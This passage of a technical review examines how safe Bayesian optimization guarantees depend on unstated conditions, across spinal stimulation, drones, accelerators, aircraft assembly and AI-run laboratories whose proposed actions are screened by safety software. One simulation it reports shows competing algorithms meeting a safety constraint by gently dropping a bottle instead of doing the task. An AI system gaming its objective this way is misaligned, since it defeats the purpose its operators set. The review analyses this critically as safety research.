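Before the clinical test, Wei and colleagues ran HdSafeBO on a computer model of the spinal cord. There, the safety function was 1 minus the highest predicted activation of any muscle. It had to be at least 0.05, which excluded settings predicted to activate any muscle above 95%. Nearly half of the 218,000 stimulation settings in their data set met this constraint.

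In the clinic, ratings replaced this formula. A therapist can lower the score for a problem nobody listed beforehand, while a formula depends only on its inputs. Ratings therefore cover a wider range of immediate hazards than a single sensor.

Ratings are less stable than sensor readings. A patient may tolerate a strong movement better in the fourth week than in the first, and two therapists may disagree about the same movement. The theorem assumes one fixed function with a known limit on the noise, and nobody has shown that a mixture of patient and therapist scores meets that assumption. A rating also covers only what people can feel or see by the time they give it. Wei and colleagues report no harm beyond the three unsafe choices, but they describe no later examination for delayed effects.

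Another possible weakness is that HdSafeBO searched a compressed description of the stimulation, which a neural network had learned from artificial data. The guarantee carries over to the real settings only if the compression preserves the distances between them. In a check on sampled settings, the correlation between the original and compressed distances was 0.97. Even so, some very different settings could end up close together after compression, and the model could then treat a dangerous setting as similar to a safe one. Wei and colleagues list this among the method's limitations.

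One of their simulations also shows how an algorithm can satisfy a safety constraint without doing the task. A simulated hand had to turn a bottle upright and hold it. The safety function depended on the bottle's speed when the attempt ended, so a slow landing counted as safe. Some of the competing algorithms learned to drop the bottle gently, which also avoided the penalty for holding it at the wrong angle.

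### Hazards of brain stimulation

Stimulating the brain carries different risks from stimulating the spinal cord. In *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025) warn that slightly too much current in the wrong place can cause seizures or unwanted effects on movement and thinking. They add that sensitivity differs between patients, so one fixed range of settings does not suit everyone.

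Their own tests were simulations with two settings, pulse amplitude and pulse width. They modelled the safety boundary on the electric charge delivered, which is proportional to amplitude times width. A pulse of 300 microamperes that lasts 100 microseconds delivers 30 nanocoulombs, and so does a pulse of 150 microamperes that lasts 200 microseconds. One advantage of a charge limit is that a clinician may know it before the first trial.

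A charge limit does not depend on where the electrode is. If 30 nanocoulombs is harmless at one contact and causes a seizure at another, both pulses satisfy the limit. Covering that hazard would require a separate limit for each contact or a measurement that warns of seizures.

Dastin-van Rijn and Widge gave their optimizer the true safety boundary, so they did not test whether an algorithm could learn it. They found that, with noisy data, standard Bayesian optimization took too many samples at the edges of the permitted region, including the safety boundary. A Gaussian process is most uncertain there because a point at the edge has neighbours on only one side. They note that for a real patient most of these samples would have been ineffective or harmful.

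SafeOpt-type algorithms sample near the edge of the safe set by design, which is acceptable if the certification is right. If the boundary is slightly wrong, the algorithm takes many of its samples where that error could make them unsafe.

As a remedy, Dastin-van Rijn and Widge propose a kernel that sets the model's uncertainty to zero along the edges, combined with a transformation that moves the safety boundary to the edge of the search region. For the weakest effects they simulated, the best method without this remedy found settings with 22% of the best possible benefit, compared with 70% with it. The remedy suits a model of benefit inside a known boundary. In a model of safety, the same kernel would give a confidence band of zero width at the edge before anyone had measured safety there, so the band could not justify certifying anything.

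Noise would also make certification slow. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge reviewed 42 studies of stimulation and drugs and found that the average effect was 0.42 times the standard deviation of a single measurement. For reaction times it was 0.27. If a safety measure were equally noisy, a clinician would need about 23 readings at one setting to detect the average effect at two standard errors, and about 55 to detect the reaction-time effect.

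### Measuring what the optimizer does not see

A related experiment on rats shows how researchers can check for effects outside the optimizer's data. In *Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement*, Dastin-van Rijn, Sachse and colleagues (2025) used ordinary Bayesian optimization to find the stimulation amplitude that gave each rat the shortest reaction time. The rats chose between two ports under a rule that changed during the session. The optimizer received only the reaction times and could use any amplitude between 0 and 350 microamperes.

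A rat can react faster by guessing, so a shorter reaction time could hide worse performance. Dastin-van Rijn and colleagues therefore also analysed accuracy, along with missed trials, the delay before each trial and any preference for one side. In an earlier part of the study, stimulation shortened reaction times by about 59 milliseconds without reducing accuracy.

They also ran sessions with amplitudes spread evenly over the whole range. This let them model how reaction time, accuracy and delay each changed with amplitude, including at amplitudes the optimizer would rarely have chosen. The design requires every amplitude in the range to be acceptable to test, so an experimenter could not use it to find out whether part of the range causes serious harm.

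### The drone that crashed

Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned the controllers of a small quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, and their experiments included a crash. In the first experiment, the drone had to move 1 metre sideways, and the algorithm adjusted two gains. The range of gains included values certain to make the drone crash.

Berkenkamp and colleagues constrained only the drone's performance, setting a threshold to avoid gains that performed significantly worse than the initial controller, which was sluggish but stable. Their performance measure penalized the drone's distance from its target, its motion and the strength of the control commands. In 30 flights, the algorithm improved the controller without choosing any gains that performed below the threshold.

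The second experiment used a more sophisticated controller and measured only the tracking error, the average distance between the drone and its target position. The constraint covered only this error, and the algorithm certified increasingly aggressive settings. High gains amplified the measurement noise, and the team stopped the experiment after the first serious crash.

Both experiments required a minimum level of performance but measured it differently. The first cost included the control commands, so aggressive settings scored worse. The tracking error did not include them, so aggressive settings looked better until the drone crashed. Changing the objective had removed a protection that nobody had written down as a safety constraint.

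The crash did show up in the measured error, because a crashed drone is far from its target. But Berkenkamp and colleagues explain that performance drops abruptly at a crash, which breaks the model's smoothness assumption. Seizures could cause the same problem. If a patient's comfort score stays high until a seizure begins, recording seizures as very low scores would not help the algorithm avoid the first one.

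The team then added a second safety function, g₂ = 0.5 − the highest angular velocity (rotation speed) during the flight, in radians per second. Angular velocity becomes high when the drone oscillates around its target. It was a useful stand-in for the danger of a crash because it rises before the drone goes out of control.

Berkenkamp and colleagues chose the angular velocity limit of 0.5 and report no measurements that link this value to crashes. The drone could hardly make the movement while keeping its peak angular velocity below 0.4, so even good settings had a margin of at most about 0.1. The team set the model's noise standard deviation to 0.1 and its prior standard deviation to 0.25. With these values, a setting that returned a margin of exactly 0.1 on every flight would need five flights before its own readings raised the lower bound on its margin above zero.

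With both constraints, the algorithm stopped before it reached the aggressive region. It found settings with more damping, which let the drone move somewhat faster without rotating too quickly. In a third experiment, the drone flew 1-metre-radius circles at 1 metre per second. The tracking error had to stay below 0.2 metres and the angular velocity below 0.5. The algorithm again tried only settings that satisfied both limits. It then used these data to raise the speed in steps to 1.8 metres per second, beyond which the tracking error would have been too large.

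The theorem did not cover any of these flights, because Berkenkamp and colleagues used a constant scaling factor of 2. They did choose cautious values for the kernel's length scale and keep it fixed during each experiment, which avoids one common source of error. The successful flights are evidence that this cautious procedure worked on this drone, with these constraints, after a crash showed that the first constraint was inadequate.

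Berkenkamp and colleagues name two other hazards that these constraints left out. Each experiment causes wear, and the best path for a robot may lead close to an obstacle. Neither the tracking error nor the angular velocity measures wear or the distance to an obstacle. The paper reports no damage from either hazard, but it describes no inspection for wear.

### Particle accelerators and hundreds of constraints

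Accelerator operators can often measure the harmful event more directly. Particles that leave the beam strike the surrounding equipment, and monitors record these losses. In *Tuning particle accelerators with safety constraints using Bayesian optimization* (2022), Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues tuned a free-electron laser and a high-intensity proton accelerator at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, adjusting up to 16 settings subject to 224 constraints.

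Their method also limited how far each new setting could be from the previous one. Such a limit needs no statistical model, because the computer can check the size of a step before it sends the command. The loss signals do need a model, because the algorithm has to predict them at settings it has not tried.

Dividing the failure probability among 224 safety functions would raise the scaling factor in the reactor example only from 2.46 to 2.57, but justifying a norm bound for each function is much harder. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no implementation before 2024 that had used the theorem's scaling factor, so the theorem probably did not cover these runs either.

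A beam loss signal detects particles that have already left the beam, so inferring damage from it takes fewer assumptions than inferring damage from a drone's angular velocity. But even 224 constraints cover only the quantities someone chose to monitor.

The table states what each guarantee would certify if all its conditions held. For HdSafeBO, this is the weaker guarantee from its own proof.

| Use | Safety measurement | Claim the guarantee would certify | Hazards left outside |
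|---|---|---|---|
| StageOpt, spinal stimulation | Numerical score, content not reported | Each chosen pattern's average score meets the threshold | Slower rehabilitation, unless the score reflected it |
| HdSafeBO, spinal stimulation | Scores from patient and therapists | Each trial is safe with probability of at least 2.3% | Effects that nobody could see or feel when scoring; none reported |
| Drone, second experiment before the crash | Tracking error | Average error stays within its limit | Loss of control at high gains, until the crash itself |
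| Drone, after the crash | Tracking error and angular velocity | Both averages stay within their limits | Wear and closeness to obstacles; no damage reported |
| Particle accelerators | Loss signals, among 224 constraints | Every constrained quantity stays within its limit on average | Effects that no monitored signal registers |

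## How does a conditional theorem come to be read as a general assurance?

Staff at a hospital or factory can learn about a SafeOpt-type algorithm from its name, an abstract or a table of test results without reading the theorem. All of these leave out conditions that the guarantee needs, so a reader can mistake a statement about one measured function for a statement about the whole experiment. The wording and tests in published papers make this mistake easy, but there seems to be no study of how often readers make it.

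### One word for several properties

In the theorem, an experiment x is safe if g(x) ≥ h, whereas in everyday speech "safe" means unlikely to harm anyone. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, use the name "suggestive definitions" for technical terms whose everyday meaning brings in connotations that nobody has argued for. One of their examples is machine learning research on fairness, where "fairness" and "discrimination" stand for simple statistics of a model's predictions. They argue that researchers lose sight of the difference and that policymakers get a false idea of how easily a system can meet ethical requirements. They do not discuss "safe", but the word can mislead in the same way, because a person who hears that an algorithm is safe learns nothing about g or h.

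The technical meaning of "unsafe" also covers events that differ greatly in seriousness. In a blog post about the conformal method, researchers at King's College London describe tests on film recommendations and on a chemical reactor. An unsafe choice is a film that the user rates too low in the first test and a reactor setting that breaks the constraint in the second.

Authors call algorithms safe, as well as experiments. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduced GoOSE, an add-on for programs that choose their own experiments. According to the abstract, GoOSE "renders any existing unsafe IML algorithm safe", where IML stands for interactive machine learning. When the existing program suggests an experiment, GoOSE allows it if the confidence band already certifies it. Otherwise, GoOSE runs other certified experiments until it can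 either certify the suggestion or remove it from the program's options.

"Any" in that sentence refers to the programs GoOSE can supervise, not the hazards it can prevent. In the reactor example, GoOSE would check a suggested feed rate for overheating but not for the toxic by-product.

A qualifier can be too broad in the same way. The King's College London researchers call their conformal method's guarantees "assumptions-free". This is accurate about the shape of the constraint function, because the method needs no bound on the function's norm. But someone still has to choose and measure a constraint, and the guarantee allows some violations.

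### What drops out between the theorem and the conclusion

Sui and colleagues state the conditions of the StageOpt theorem in full, but not in the parts of the paper a hurried reader is likely to read first.

| | Abstract | Theorem 1 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety functions | Unknown | Norm at most B, with given Lipschitz constants | Sampled from Gaussian processes, in a static environment |
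| Safe seed | Not mentioned | Not empty, and meets every threshold | Not mentioned |
| Noise | Not mentioned | Sub-Gaussian, with a given parameter | Not mentioned |
| Scaling factor | Not mentioned | Set by the formula | Not mentioned |
| Safety claim | Guarantees for satisfying the safety constraints | Every query meets every threshold, with probability at least 1 − δ | "The whole sampling process is guaranteed to be safe with high probability" |

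The phrase "whole sampling process" corresponds to "for every round t ≥ 1" in the theorem, so it means all of the queries. A physician could easily read it as everything that happens to the patient during those queries. In the clinical test, that would include the current's frequency and amplitude, which StageOpt did not choose, and any effect on the patient's recovery that the safety score did not reflect.

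The conclusion also describes the safety functions differently from the theorem. Two sentences before the claim about the whole process, Sui and colleagues mention functions sampled from Gaussian processes. The theorem concerns one fixed function. A guarantee for random functions would be weaker because it would hold only on average over many possible patients.

In the GoOSE abstract, the sentence after the claim about unsafe algorithms mentions "regularity assumptions in terms of a Gaussian process prior". A specialist would understand that the guarantee depends on the function's smoothness. The paper introduces the norm bound B and the safe seed only in its second section. No abstract has room for every condition, and this one at least warns readers that there are some. But a reader who does not know what "regularity assumptions" means would have no reason to ask for the value of B.

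### A proof for one algorithm and a test of another

A paper can contain a correct proof and a successful experiment that the proof does not cover. When an implementation uses a heuristic scaling factor, "all theoretical safety guarantees are lost", as Fiedler and colleagues write in their short paper on control. The algorithm in the proof and the one in the experiment have the same name, so a reader who doesn't compare their settings will assume the guarantee applies to the experiment.

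Sui and colleagues write that their tests on artificial functions show StageOpt can achieve its theoretical guarantees. They drew these functions from a Gaussian process on a grid of 625 candidates. If g is such a function and K is the matrix of kernel values on the grid, the squared norm gᵀK⁻¹g has a chi-squared distribution with 625 degrees of freedom, so the norm is almost always close to √625 = 25. The theorem requires a norm bound B at least that large and multiplies the posterior standard deviation by a factor larger than B, but the paper illustrates the search with a band of only 2 posterior standard deviations.

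A band this narrow can still work well in such tests, because when the model and the test functions come from the same Gaussian process, each function deviates from the posterior mean about as much as the model predicts. Success then depends on this match, which the theorem does not require and which may not hold for a patient's nervous system.

The same gap can appear in a paper that tries to close it. In their December 2025 paper on noise, Tokmak and colleagues criticize the use of a fixed scaling factor and write that their own guarantees hold in practice. Their formula requires the norm of each function. They knew the norm in the artificial examples because they had scaled those functions to have a norm of 1. They also used 1 when they tuned a simulated robot arm, but they had not constructed the robot's functions, so the guarantee there depends on an assumed value.

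Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) offer a third variation in *Quantum Safe-Set Bayesian Optimization for Quality Improvement in Fuselage Assembly*. Their method chooses the forces with which actuators push and pull one section of an aircraft's body until it fits the next. Their safety result is that, whenever the confidence band for the safety function holds, every selected combination of forces satisfies the constraint. The proof takes three lines, and the difficult part is showing that the band holds. They write that it holds with the chosen probability for a suitable scaling factor, but their appendix gives a formula only for the objective's factor. Without a formula for the safety function's factor, a reader can't check whether the experiments met the condition.

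Lipton and Steinhardt describe a related habit, in which researchers add a theorem that lends authority to a paper without supporting its main claim. One of their examples is the paper that introduced Adam, a popular method for training neural networks. It includes a convergence theorem for convex problems, although the paper is mainly about non-convex ones, and other researchers later found that the proof was wrong. The SafeOpt theorem, by contrast, is relevant and its proof is sound, so it would support the experiments if they met its conditions.

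### From a satisfied constraint to a secure system

Tokmak and colleagues write in their introduction that tuning a safety-critical system requires guarantees "to ensure secure operation of the system". Shortly afterwards, they add that safe Bayesian optimization provides probabilistic safety guarantees. When they set out the mathematical problem, they define safety as running only experiments with positive constraint values. The introduction describes what users need, and does not claim that the algorithm provides all of it. But a reader can easily connect the two, with reasoning like this:

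1. With high probability, g(xₜ) ≥ 0 at every query.
2. Whenever g(x) ≥ 0, the system operates securely at x.
3. Therefore, with high probability, the system operates securely at every query.

The theorem supports the first statement. The second is a claim about the machine, and someone has to establish it by studying the machine.

In the robot simulation, the second statement would be hard to defend. The arm had to move its hand to a target, and the constraint required only that the distance to the target decrease enough. An arm could satisfy this while its elbow hit a person standing next to it. The objective rewarded small control inputs, but no constraint limited them. Over 200 iterations, the algorithm found better settings and never violated the constraint. This is a good result for a simulated arm with nobody near it, but it doesn't show whether the arm would avoid collisions.

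The fuselage paper has a similar gap between the harms that motivate the constraint and the one that it measures. Liu and colleagues write that the forces must not cause material failure, excessive residual stress or other damage. Their safety function is

g(F) = 1 − FI(F),

where F is the list of forces and FI is the Tsai–Wu index, which combines the stresses in a composite material into one number. The material counts as failing if the index exceeds 1. If some combination of forces has an index of 0.8, g is 0.2 and the algorithm can certify it, even if it leaves behind more residual stress than the aircraft can tolerate.

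Liu and colleagues acknowledge this in their conclusion, where they list residual stress, actuator limits, local deformation, fixture access and uncertainty in assembly as constraints that a real factory may need to add. Yet in the abstract they write that the method reduces the gap between sections "while maintaining structural safety". Someone who read only the abstract would not know that structural safety meant one index.

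### Tests that share the algorithm's definition of safety

An experiment could in principle expose a poorly chosen safety function g, but only if the researchers measure something that the algorithm does not. A test that only counts violations of g will miss the same hazards that the algorithm misses.

In the main fuselage tests, Liu and colleagues replaced the slow structural simulation with surrogate models, fast approximations trained on its results. They counted violations using the surrogate for the Tsai–Wu index rather than the optimizer's own predictions. This checks the optimizer, whose confidence band could have been wrong about the surrogate, but it doesn't check the surrogate itself. If the surrogate gives an index of 0.95 where the true value is 1.05, the algorithm receives a margin of 0.05 and the test records no violation, even though the material would fail. They also ran selected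 force combinations in the structural simulation, and they show the gaps it calculated between the sections.

Such tests are still useful for comparing algorithms. With two actuators and the lower of two noise levels, the new method had no violations in 188 stages, each of which tried one combination of forces. A competing method that tests points near the boundary had violations in 171 of 795 stages. With eight actuators, the competing method violated the constraint in more than half of its stages and the new method in none. These results are strong evidence that restricting the search to certified settings prevents many violations of the index, but they are not evidence that it reduces violations of limits the index leaves out.

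### What zero violations shows

Even for the measured constraint, a clean record supports less than it seems to. Suppose each run has a violation with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that n runs all avoid violations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For five runs, the limit is 45%. An algorithm that fails in 20% of runs on average would still complete five runs without a failure about a third of the time, since 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

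| Independent runs without a violation | Upper limit on the failure rate per run, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Liu and colleagues ran five trials of each method in each setting, with different starting points. They report violation rates for their method in five settings: one artificial problem, and two versions of the fuselage problem at two noise levels each. None of these 25 runs had a violation, and they conclude that the safe set "consistently prevents the selection of unsafe force configurations". This is a fair description of the runs, but even if the failure rate were the same in all five settings, 25 clean runs would only limit it to about 11%. An engineer who wanted evidence for a failure rate below 1% would need about 300.

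Stages in the same run are not independent, because they share the same model and the same starting points. If the model is wrong about a region, the algorithm may try many bad settings there, and if the model is right there may be no violations at all. Counting the 188 clean stages instead of the much smaller number of runs would give a limit of 1.6%, but that calculation assumes the stages are independent.

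The paper's results on the artificial problem show an example of this dependence. Ordinary Bayesian optimization without a safety constraint had an average violation rate of 39.2% over five trials, with a standard deviation of 47.9 percentage points. Two trials with violations at 98% of queries and three with none would give almost exactly these figures. Treating the queries as independent would suggest that every run mixes safe queries and violations, but a run may well consist almost entirely of one or the other.

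StageOpt chose no unsafe patterns in 564 trials on one patient. If the trials were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of unsafe patterns would be 0.53% per trial, or about three in the next 564 trials. But the trials were all part of a single run, and the algorithm used earlier results to choose each pattern. For estimating the share of complete runs on new patients that would include an unsafe pattern, the sample size is one, and the upper confidence limit is a share of 95%.

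Both limits apply only to what the safety score measured. If nobody recorded a harm, the 564 trials give no upper limit on its rate.

Readers can also take a theorem and a set of test runs without violations as confirming each other. If the theorem's conditions hold, the failure rate is at most δ, and no test runs are needed to establish this. If nobody has shown that the conditions hold, the theorem can't be used to bound the failure rate, and the five runs are the only evidence for the claim. An engineer who reads "guaranteed with 99% probability" beside "zero violations" may believe that the experiment has confirmed the 99%, but five runs without a violation are also compatible with a failure rate of 45%.

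Simulations can easily provide enough runs to bound a failure rate. When Fiedler and colleagues gave SafeOpt the correct norm for one artificial function, none of 10,000 runs had a violation, which limits the failure rate for that function to about 0.03%. They could supply the correct norm because they had constructed the function, but the norm is unknown when the function describes a reactor or a patient.

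### What three reviewers asked

Peer reviewers are well placed to notice when a claim goes beyond what has been proved. The machine learning conference NeurIPS publishes reviews of the papers it accepts, and its reviews of *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) show what three reviewers asked about GoOSE.

The first reviewer praised the idea of adding safety tests to an existing program to make "provably safe decisions" and called the work technically sound. The reviewer's questions were about the explanation of the algorithm, which they found hard to follow, and the computation needed to maintain the certified sets.

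The second reviewer called the guarantees strong and wrote that "the assumptions appear to be standard." This reviewer's main concern was whether GoOSE was better than an earlier method, in theory or in experiments. The assumptions were standard in that earlier papers had made them too, but that doesn't help a user find a valid norm bound for a particular machine.

The third reviewer correctly stated the method's main assumption, which is that a sufficiently smooth constraint function determines what is safe, so measurements at one point can show that nearby points are safe too. A few sentences later, the reviewer described the resulting algorithm as "guaranteed to remain in safe states". The same paragraph states the condition, so this is not a misreading, but someone who quoted only the later phrase would leave the condition out.

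None of the three reviewers asked how a user would obtain the norm bound or the safe seed, or what the constraint would leave out in a real application. Reviewers have to judge whether a result is new and correct, and a theorem can be both even if nobody can verify its conditions in a factory. The NeurIPS reviews show that a paper can get through review without anyone raising these questions in writing, but they concern only one paper, so they can't show what reviewers usually let pass.

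### Do equations make readers less critical?

Some experimental evidence suggests that mathematics can make research look better than it is. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of research from two published abstracts, one in evolutionary anthropology and one in sociology. He added a sentence from an unrelated paper to one of the abstracts, with an equation that made no sense there. Participants tended to rate the abstract with the equation more highly.

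This effect did not appear among participants with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine, a group that would include most of the engineers who use SafeOpt-type algorithms and the physicians who test them. It might matter more for a manager or an official with a different background who has to approve an experiment. Even then, the comparison is loose, because the SafeOpt theorem is meaningful mathematics and Eriksson asked about the quality of research, not the safety of an experiment.

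Lipton and Steinhardt suspect that equations influence specialists too. When Lipton was a doctoral student, an experienced colleague told him that a paper needed more equations, because reviewers take them as a sign of technical depth. They also describe "mathiness", a mixture of formal and informal claims whose relationship is unclear to the reader. Mathiness can hide a step like the one from the formal definition of "safe", g(x) ≥ h, to the informal need for a secure system. Their paper is an opinion piece with selected examples, some from their own work. They do not measure how common these habits are, and they call their account of the causes speculation.

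### What the field says about its own conditions

The paper by Sui and colleagues states every condition of its theorem, so it would be unfair to conclude that researchers conceal them. Sui and colleagues name the norm bound and the Lipschitz condition in the introduction, before they state any result, and warn in the closing discussion that Gaussian processes need a well-specified prior and kernel.

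Other researchers repeat the conditions, sometimes to promote an alternative. The King's College London researchers explain that the earlier guarantees hold only if the optimizer has information, such as a norm bound, that users may find hard to specify. Fiedler and colleagues go further and conclude that, as long as safety depends on a numerical bound on the norm, nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice. They are specialists who develop such algorithms, and they published this criticism for the control engineers most likely to use them.

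These critics ask whether the algorithm keeps g above its threshold. A reader who takes their advice and switches to LoSBO still gets a guarantee about g, and can misread it in the same way.

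## Does the same limit apply when AI systems propose or screen experiments?

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the basic cycle of a self-driving laboratory, in which software chooses the experiments and automated equipment runs them. The software selects an experiment using what it has learned so far and translates the experiment into a protocol, a list of commands for the equipment. The equipment runs the protocol, instruments record the results, and the software updates its model and selects again.

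A SafeOpt-type algorithm can select experiments. Other safety software checks each command before it reaches the equipment, whoever proposed the experiment. Neither can account for a hazard that nobody has represented in its variables or rules. A method that compares theories about the world can cover a harm that nobody has measured, but only if its theories describe that harm and someone has included it in the definition of harm.

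Some laboratories now use large language models to plan experiments or write protocols, and these models can propose experiments that the SafeOpt theorem doesn't cover. Suppose a model proposes adding a solvent to the reactor. The theorem applies to a fixed list of candidates, which might contain only feed rates. The engineer could add solvent concentration as a second input, but she would then need a kernel, a norm bound and a Lipschitz constant that are valid for both inputs. The solvent might also form a new toxic substance, which the safety function would not detect if it measures only temperature.

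### Checking commands before they reach the equipment

*Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that scientists and AI systems write each experiment as a structured description of what to mix and measure. Software checks the description against the devices' limits and the laboratory's current state, then translates it into commands. The team used this design to run an ionic conductivity experiment in a battery laboratory at the University of Michigan. Such checks can reject a command to heat a sample beyond a heater's range, but they can reject a mixture that gives off a toxic gas only if someone has written a rule about it.

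*Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for self-driving laboratories, relies on two mathematical tools. One is the operational design domain, a term from vehicle automation for the conditions under which a system is meant to work. The framework defines a laboratory's domain by inequalities cᵢ(s) ≤ 0, where the state s lists quantities such as temperatures, pressures, robot positions and stocks of materials. If the reactor must stay at or below 150 degrees, for instance, one cᵢ(s) is the temperature minus 150.

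The other tool, a control barrier function, keeps the system within such limits while an experiment is running. It is a function b(s) that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its boundary, such as the number of degrees left before the temperature limit. In a common form, the rule is

db/dt ≥ −γ · b(s),

where γ is a positive constant. With 12 degrees left and γ = 0.5 per minute, the temperature may rise by at most 6 degrees per minute. With 2 degrees left, it may rise by at most 1 degree per minute. After t minutes, at least 12 · exp(−0.5t) degrees remain, so the temperature never reaches the limit. If an AI system requests heating that would raise the temperature by 9 degrees per minute, the software substitutes the closest command that obeys the rule.

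This guarantee has no failure probability, because it assumes that the equations for the reactor are correct and that the sensors measure its true state. It also requires that some command can satisfy the rule, and none can if the reaction releases heat faster than the cooling can remove it. A laboratory could use a barrier function together with SafeOpt. SafeOpt would choose the feed rate from earlier results, and the barrier function would limit the temperature during each experiment.

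A barrier function for temperature would allow the same commands in reactor A and reactor B, since the by-product is not part of the state. An operational design domain can do better if chemists already know which materials are dangerous together. It can forbid combining two reagents that form a toxic substance, even if the laboratory has no sensor for that substance. *Safe-SDL* mentions ChemCrow, a chemistry assistant that checks requested compounds against lists of controlled chemicals.

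The framework's examples show how much depends on sensors. In one incident, an AI-directed synthesis made the intended product along with an unexpected ring-shaped by-product that had the same mass-to-charge ratio, so standard mass spectrometry initially failed to tell them apart. The system continued as if the synthesis had succeeded and ended with a complex mixture. The damage was mainly to the science, and the remedy was to add nuclear magnetic resonance as a second measurement. *Safe-SDL* attributes incidents such as overheated reactions and robot collisions to gaps in the operational design domain, inadequate sensors or poorly checked procedures.

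In another example, the safety software worked. It rejected a planner's command to add all of a catalyst at once because a simulation predicted a temperature spike to 300 °C. The planner then proposed adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. The prediction required a good model of the heat the reaction releases, which may not exist for a new reaction. This first version of the framework leaves deployment results to later versions, so it offers little evidence of how often the software would miss a hazard.

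### What a laboratory's data can hide

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, review methods for choosing experiments. They write that SafeOpt assumes a known safe seed and a model of the constraint, and that guarantees from control barrier functions also depend on a model. This summarizes the SafeOpt theorem's conditions correctly but very briefly. Both methods represent only the hazards that the constraint describes.

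Their review also contains a general form of the two-reactor argument, about scientific claims instead of hazards. If two explanations predict the same records for every action the laboratory can take, repeating the experiment cannot distinguish them.

The conditions that software requests can also differ from those the equipment produces. SafeOpt relates the temperature margin to the requested feed rate. A pump that always delivers 10% too much causes no problem, because the readings already reflect the error. But if the pump starts to deliver 10% too much halfway through the run, a request for a feed rate of 3.4 delivers 3.74, which is outside the range the algorithm certified.

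Discarded data can make a dangerous setting look safe. Suppose the temperature margin at a feed rate is 4 degrees in half of the batches and −6 degrees in the other half, an average of −1. If an alarm stops the hot batches and the laboratory throws out their incomplete data, the remaining readings average 4 degrees. Xu and colleagues show that this bias arises whenever a higher result makes a trial more likely to count as valid. A laboratory using safe optimization therefore has to keep the data from stopped runs or account for their absence.

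Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* that the same recipe for a soft material, such as a gel, polymer or colloid, can give different results depending on the order of the steps, their timing and the surroundings. An optimizer that models only the recipe can repeatedly choose settings that look promising but fail because of an unobserved confounder, a factor that affects the results but is missing from the data. For example, if humidity affects a safety reading and all the readings come from dry days, the confidence band may be wrong on a humid day.

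Chen and colleagues list safe exploration among the field's open problems, partly because failures are often the only sign of where a limit lies. For example, a mixture may flow normally until it suddenly gels and clogs the dispenser. They recommend recording such failures and learning from them, which is reasonable when the only harm is a clogged dispenser. But a SafeOpt-type algorithm is supposed to find the limit without any failures, and a sudden failure gives it as little warning as the drone's crash did.

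### A bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to screen an AI system's actions without estimating a safety function. The method compares many theories of how the world works and rejects an action if the probability of harm is too high under any theory that is still plausible.

Each theory i assigns probabilities to all possible sequences of observations. It has a prior probability P(i), which Bayes' rule updates to a posterior probability P(i | data). For any proposed action, each theory also gives a probability of harm H, a specified event that either happens or doesn't. One theory in the list, i*, must be true and have a prior probability greater than zero.

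The proof first shows that the true theory is unlikely ever to look very implausible. If the observations come from the true theory, the reciprocal of its posterior probability does not increase on average from one observation to the next. A standard result for such quantities, Ville's inequality, then implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(i* | data) ≥ δ · P(i*) at all times.

For example, if the true theory has a prior of 5% and δ = 0.01, there is a 99% chance that its posterior never falls below 0.05%.

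The method then ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ · P(i*), the true theory stays in this credible set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. The highest probability of harm in the set is then at least as high as the true one:

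P(H | true theory) ≤ max P(H | i) over all i in the credible set.

This holds for every proposed action and at all times together.

The engineer could apply this to reactors A and B. Suppose she gives A a prior of 95% and B 5%, and defines harm as either the temperature or the by-product exceeding its limit. With δ = 0.01, she sets α = 0.0004, just below 0.01 × 0.05. An AI system proposes a feed rate of 3.4. The theory for reactor B is in the credible set and predicts harm, so the method rejects the proposal, although nobody has measured the by-product. SafeOpt would have certified this feed rate from the temperature readings.

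But temperature and yield readings can't change the probability of reactor B, so the method will reject every new feed rate for the rest of the run. The engineer needs evidence about the by-product. Suppose she makes a little of the product at 3.4 in a contained test reactor and uses a chemical analysis that is right 99% of the time. One clean result lowers the probability of reactor B to about 0.053%, which is still above α. A second clean result from an independent test lowers it to about 0.0005%, which is below α, so the theory leaves the credible set.

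This example requires the more general of the paper's two bounds. The simpler bound, for independent observations from one fixed distribution, requires every pair of theories to predict different observations, but the theories for A and B predict the same ones.

### How the harm bound compares with SafeOpt

| | SafeOpt theorem | Bayesian harm bound |
|---|---|---|
| What is unknown | One safety function | Which of many theories is true |
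| Condition that data cannot confirm | The norm is at most B | The true theory has a positive prior |
| What the user needs at the start | A safe seed | A list of theories with prior probabilities |
| What counts as unsafe | A safety function below its threshold | The specified event H |
| Measurement of the harm | Every experiment must give a reading of g | Not required if the theories describe the harm |
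| What holds with probability at least 1 − δ | Every query satisfies the constraint | No true probability of harm exceeds its bound |
| What remains outside | Quantities without a safety function | Events outside H, and worlds outside the list |

The definition of harm determines what the bound covers. If the engineer had defined harm as overheating alone, 3.4 would have had the same low probability of harm under both theories. The method would have accepted 3.4, even though one theory predicts that the by-product will exceed its limit.

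Bengio and colleagues allow a specification in ordinary language, with different theories representing its possible interpretations. The event could then be as broad as injury to a person, but they list turning such a specification into a usable variable as an open problem. The theories would also have to describe how people might get hurt. If every theory leaves out the by-product, the true theory is missing and the guarantee no longer applies.

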